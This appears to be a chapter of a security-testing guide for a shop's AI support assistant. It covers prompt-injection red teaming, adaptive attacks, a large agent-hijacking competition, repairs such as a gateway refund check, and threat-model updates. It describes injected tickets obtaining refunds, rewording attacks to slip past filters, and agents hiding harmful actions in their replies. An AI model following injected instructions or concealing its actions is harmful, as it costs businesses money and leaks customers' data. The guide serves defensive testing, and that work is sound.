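An assessor may be an auditor, a large customer or a new head of security. They need to trace any finding to its tests, from there to the results, and from the results to the decision that somebody made. For each release, the shop should keep:

- the threat model and the list of findings, as they stood on that date
- the test cases and the full configuration of the version tested
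- the results of every run, including invalid runs and the reasons for repeating them
- the judge's measured error rates, with the labelled examples behind them
- the coverage statement
- the accepted risks, with owners and expiry dates
- the release decision, the conditions in force and the names of those who signed
- the plan for tests in production, and their results so far

The law requires much of this for high-risk systems. The amended Act on EUR-Lex requires the technical documentation to include a plan for monitoring the system after release, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists documented error rates and recorded robustness tests among the evidence of compliance with that article of the Act.

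The team should save the conditions for release before the results arrive, with a date that nobody can alter. Otherwise an assessor can't tell whether the version met the original conditions or somebody changed them to fit the version. The team should also keep a record of failed releases. If the gate has never blocked a release, the assessor can test it by asking the team to remove the refund limit from a test copy and submit that copy for release.

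## Repairing failures and renewing the tests

When a test finds an attack that works, the team has to repair the system and then check that the repair stops more than that one attack. Rerunning a fixed suite, a stored set of attacks that doesn't change, can show that an old failure hasn't come back, but the suite becomes less useful for judging whether the system resists new attacks as it ages.

### Why a fixed suite loses value

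Anyone can read the attacks in a public suite, including the people who train models and filters. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that because training sets of known attacks are small, models quickly learn to resist the particular patterns in them but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

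The same thing can happen within the development team. A programmer who sees attack 17 succeed every night may add a sentence about that attack to the system prompt. The attack then fails and the score improves, but a reworded version still works.

An adaptive attack is one developed against the particular system under test. CAISI measured the effect of adapting attacks in AgentDojo, using the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent as in its experiment with repeated attempts. That version of the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI developed new attacks for it using randomly selected user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

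The red teamers tested the new attacks on tasks they had set aside, so the attacks can't have worked merely by exploiting quirks of the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and workplace chat. An attacker may therefore need to know the model but not the application. Anyone can rent the model the shop uses and practise on a rough imitation of a support assistant, and the shop will never see the failed attempts.

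Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it more successful. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The success rate of the most successful attack against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, picked from cases where the model was vulnerable. Some of the difference probably comes from that selection.

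### The 2026 competition

Competitions are another way to find attacks that no suite contains. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, and used it to try to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In most scenarios the agent's reply also had to conceal what it had done.

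The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are hard to interpret because the participants chose which model to attack, how, and how often. If they had also made 272,000 careless attempts that all failed, every rate would have fallen sharply without any model becoming safer. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the results. The second figure matters more to an attacker who wants one particular outcome. A team also cannot use the 0.5% in the formula for repeated attempts, because it combines thousands of different attacks, many of them experiments.

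Some rules favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters. Other rules made success harder by setting conditions on the model's reply as well as its action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the remaining conditions in only about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. The shop loses the same money whether or not the reply mentions the refund, so the 16% is closer to the figure it needs.

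Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, but the bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants.

The competition gives better evidence about how the models compare. Participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable. Successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a reworded attack as new, so the rise doesn't show that participants kept finding new weaknesses. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

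Afterwards, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A team that collects attacks should therefore prefer those that have worked against a strong model.

This matters when a team downloads the competition's public attacks. The organisers published 95, chosen because they had beaten Qwen and failed against every closed model, so a team whose assistant uses one of those closed models should expect a clean result. The organisers held back other attacks to keep the benchmark useful for later evaluations, and they plan new competitions every quarter (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). CAISI also receives data from the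 competition and says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use them to improve its own measurements.

### Figures for current models

Most of the models in the competition now have successors. The table compares one competition model with three later models and includes the browser result for Opus 5 that The Decoder reported.

| Model | Attack | Successes |
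|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 attempts by competition participants | 0.5% of attempts; 13 of 37 scenarios |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's adaptive attacker, up to 150 attempts per scenario | 40% of scenarios; 64% when it used only turn injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Four adaptive attack tools on AgentDojo | At most 6 of 97 scenarios for any one tool |

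The rows differ in the attacker, the number of attempts, the agent's work and what counts as a success, so they don't form a ranking. None covers the newest Claude models, which came out on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The Haiku 5.5 result, from Damianakis and Psounis, is also hard to interpret, because either the model is robust or the four tools are weak attackers. AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded against the model in 4 of the 97 scenarios, so adapting added only two. The same tools did far better against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. One of the two methods that Damianakis and Psounis tested started with the fixed attack, which succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios on the first attempt. It reworked the attack after each failure and reached 67.0% within 529 attempts, though repeating the original attack would also have raised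 the rate.

Even a single developer's tests can rank the same model differently. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On Anthropic's safety tests for coding and computer use, the model scored between two earlier ones, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The shop should look for the test that best matches its own assistant, which uses tools and reads text from strangers.

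OpenAI trains an attacker model, GPT-Red, against other models that are learning to resist it. GPT-Red found working attacks on every GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the company's most robust model to date. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to measure robustness, but the results partly reflect how well the new model has learned to resist this particular attacker, so results from attackers not used in training are more informative.

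### Choosing a repair for F1

Suppose that in the nightly tests, a ticket written to look like a staff decision gets a refund on an expired order in 12 of 100 runs. This disproves F1's claim that no ticket causes such a payment. The shop has four possible repairs.

| Repair | What could still get past it | What a single run can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the system prompt | The same request with a different pretext | Nothing about the model's behaviour |
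| Filter incoming tickets | Text that doesn't resemble a known attack | That the filter stops one particular ticket |
| Retrain or replace the model | Techniques missing from the training data | Nothing about the model's behaviour |
| Check the return period in the tool gateway | A wrong date, or a route around the gateway | That the gateway refuses a particular expired order, whatever the ticket says |

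A new sentence in the system prompt takes five minutes to write and may help, but nothing forces the model to follow it.

A filter is a separate program, often a classifier, that blocks suspicious text before the model receives it. If its version and settings stay the same, it will normally treat the same ticket the same way each time, so one run shows whether it stops that ticket, but not whether it stops other wordings. He, Wang and colleagues found that an injected instruction could get past a filter if it was rewritten so that it no longer read like a command. A filter, a defence that relies on training and a defence that looks for suspicious changes in an agent's actions all did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against the group up to 50% of the time.

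The shop can't retrain a model that another company hosts unless that company offers retraining. It can switch to a different model, but then it has to repeat every test that involves the model, because any behaviour may have changed.

Checking the return period in the gateway takes the decision away from the model. The gateway uses the order number to look up the delivery date in the shop's own database, where the wording of a ticket can't change it. The gateway ignores any date the model supplies, and if the return period has ended, it sends the request to an employee.

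This is the only one of the four repairs that lets the tester check F1's claim with deterministic tests, which give the same result on every run. The tester sends handmade requests for four orders: one on the last day of its return period, one a day past it, one with no recorded delivery date and one that arrived in two parcels. In another test, the tester tries to reach the refund service without going through the gateway. These tests can still miss a programming error.

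The gateway check doesn't stop a customer from talking the model into refunding a recent order for a kettle that works, and it has no effect on emails. The shop might therefore keep the new sentence in the prompt to reduce the number of bad requests that reach the gateway, without relying on that sentence for F1.

Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the surrounding system, because the same attacks worked on so many models. Damianakis and Psounis took 351 injections that had succeeded against an unprotected agent and replayed each one once against each of three such defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% succeeded again, depending on the defence. Some of the others would have failed anyway, since an attack that works once doesn't work every time, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. The defences also lowered the agent's success on legitimate tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.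 A check on a single date should interfere with the shop's legitimate tasks much less than general restrictions on what an agent may do.

### Training on too few kinds of attack

Retraining can stop the attacks in the training data but leave others working. In an example given by Damianakis and Psounis, training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The example comes from He, Wang and colleagues, whose original experiment is less dramatic than the example suggests.

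In a pilot study on Qwen3-4B, researchers added attacks from an automated attacker to a training set of fixed attacks. The attacker had found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. After training, the model was better at resisting attacks like those in the training set, but one unseen family of attacks succeeded more often.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
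|---|---|---|
| Success of one unseen family of attacks | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Average success of unseen fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Success of an adaptive attack | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack present | 61.9% | 49.5% |

On average, the training made the model more resistant to unseen attacks, with one family as an exception. That family's five-point rise may even be chance. If all 420 of the study's fixed-attack cases had used that family, and the two measurements were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11. The 12-point loss on legitimate tasks is larger and would matter to any shop.

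The researchers also rewarded an automated attacker for using varied strategies. Over five rounds, the success rate of another unseen attack against the newly trained models fell from 50% to 20%. Without that reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The final rates are only five points apart, so the 30-point drop may overstate the value of variety.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, the system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 describes early versions of the model that had learned to recognise injected instructions in tool results but had also become more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the conversation. The shop's customers often paste text into tickets, so a model that had improved on F6 could have become worse on the ticket route.

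He, Wang and colleagues propose training the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. In their tests on two small models, every adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. This approach suits F6, where an honest customer asks a question and a supplier's manual contains the attack. It offers little protection for F1, where the customer is the attacker and the request itself contains the attack.

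### Retesting a repair

Before changing anything, the tester reproduces the failure in the recorded configuration and measures how often it occurs. This takes more than a few runs, because an attack that works 10% of the time needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If the tester can't reproduce a confirmed payment, the failure stays open.

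The programmer then makes the repair, and the tester reruns the original attack. The tester next runs variants that keep the idea of the attack but change its wording, language or place in the conversation. Someone other than the programmer should write the variants, since the programmer will tend to think of the cases the repair already handles.

Held-out attacks are attacks that the people making repairs have never seen. The tester should hold out whole techniques, because if ten rewordings of one trick are in the fixed suite and ten more are in the held-out set, a repair aimed at that trick will pass both. The table gives invented results for two of the repairs.

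| Test | Before repair | New sentence in the prompt | Gateway check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, 100 runs | 12 payments | 0 | 0 |
| Variants, 200 runs | 19 payments | 7 | 0 |
| Held-out attacks, 200 runs | 11 payments | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless counterparts, 200 runs | 196 correct | 185 correct | 195 correct |

A team that reran only the original attack would have accepted the new sentence. But it barely helps against the held-out attacks, which use other techniques, and in the harmless counterparts it makes the assistant refuse some customers who are owed a refund. With the gateway check, the log might show that the model still requested about 40 undeserved refunds and the gateway stopped them all, in which case F1 now depends entirely on the gateway.

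The harmless counterparts should include cases close to the new rule. For the gateway check, these are a refund on the last permitted day and a late refund that an employee has approved as an exception.

After that, someone who knows what the repair is attacks the repaired version for a fixed time. A language model can do some of this work. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacking model succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of independent ones. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched human red teamers with a single attack and did better when it could try its attacks on the target first. A small team can set up the same loop with a test copy of its assistant. It should copy OpenAI's rule of rejecting any attack that uses access a real attacker wouldn't have. For F1, the attacking model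 may only write tickets.

Finally, the tester adds the original attack and the most successful variants to the fixed suite, with a note on the cause and the date. The handmade requests to the gateway go into the control tests that run on every code change.

### Keeping the suite current

A held-out attack stops being held out once a programmer reads its transcript. The tester should then move it to the fixed suite and replace it with a new held-out attack, preferably one that uses a different technique. The shop might replace a quarter of its held-out set every three months, and sooner if somebody publishes a technique that the set lacks.

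New attacks can come from the team's own red teaming, incidents, competitions and research. Google uses internal and external programmes to catalogue new attacks on its Workspace assistant, which it then uses to improve its defences. One of Anthropic's system cards lists a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, alongside an outside benchmark and adaptive attackers. A shop with four programmers could offer a modest reward for successful attacks on a test copy with invented customers.

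Replacing attacks makes trends harder to interpret. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 4% in the month when the shop adds 20 new attacks, the assistant may be no worse than before. The tester can check by running the previous version of the assistant on the new attacks too. Anthropic used a new benchmark for part of its comparison of prompt injection robustness between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and such a comparison is valid only if both models face the same tests.

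Old attacks can run less often. For example, if an attack has failed for a year and three others test the same weakness, the team can move it from the nightly run to the release run. The team should keep at least one attack for every failure it has repaired.

### From test results back to the threat model

A successful attack may contradict one of the team's existing findings, as it did with F1, or show that the threat model is incomplete. Suppose the gap in the shop's six findings leads to an incident. A customer pastes a fraudulent website's message into a ticket, and an instruction injected into that message makes the assistant email the customer's order history to a stranger.

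The engineer on call first routes all outgoing emails to employees for approval. The team then searches the stored traces for other emails to addresses that don't belong to the customer who opened the ticket, because the first incident noticed may not be the first that occurred. The team can't rely on customers to report such cases, since the competition produced thousands of attacks in which the agent's reply gave no sign of what it had done.

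The reviewers add a seventh finding.

| Field | F7: ticket text can send data to a stranger |
|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Anyone whose text a customer might paste into a ticket |
| **Entry route** | From an outside website or message, through the customer, into the prompt |
| **Asset** | Personal data |
| **Control relied on** | None |
| **Claim that must hold** | The email service sends messages only to the address on the ticket's customer account |
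| **Severity** | Critical |

The claim is about the email service, so the tester can check it without the language model, as with the refund limit. The reviewers also correct the data flow diagram, which had treated everything in a ticket as the customer's own words, and make the same correction for staff notes that quote customers. Blocking only the fraudulent website's message would have left both routes open.

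Test results can also change a finding's severity rating or an assumption about attackers. If red teamers needed two days to evade the fraud classifier last year and now need ten minutes with a language model's help, the reviewers should no longer assume that only experts will try. A finding can become less severe too, for example after the refund limit moves into code, but the reviewers should lower its rating only once the test for that limit passes.

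A full design review after every change would bring work to a halt. The shop could use these rules:

| Change | New design review? |
|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | No, unless the team relies on the new wording as a control |
| New version of the language model | Only if it adds an ability that the application will use, such as reading images or remembering past customers |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Yes, for every route that can reach the tool |
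| New source of text for the prompt | Yes |
| New people who can edit an existing source | Yes, even if no code changes |
| Higher refund limit | Only of the severity of findings that involve refunds |
| Newly published attack technique | Only if it needs a route or access that the threat model treats as impossible |
| Incident through a route missing from the diagram | Yes, including similar routes |

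All of these changes still need tests, and a review can be short. If the shop lets a second group of suppliers edit manuals, two people might need half an hour to check who can upload what, whether an employee sees each upload first, and which findings depend on those answers.
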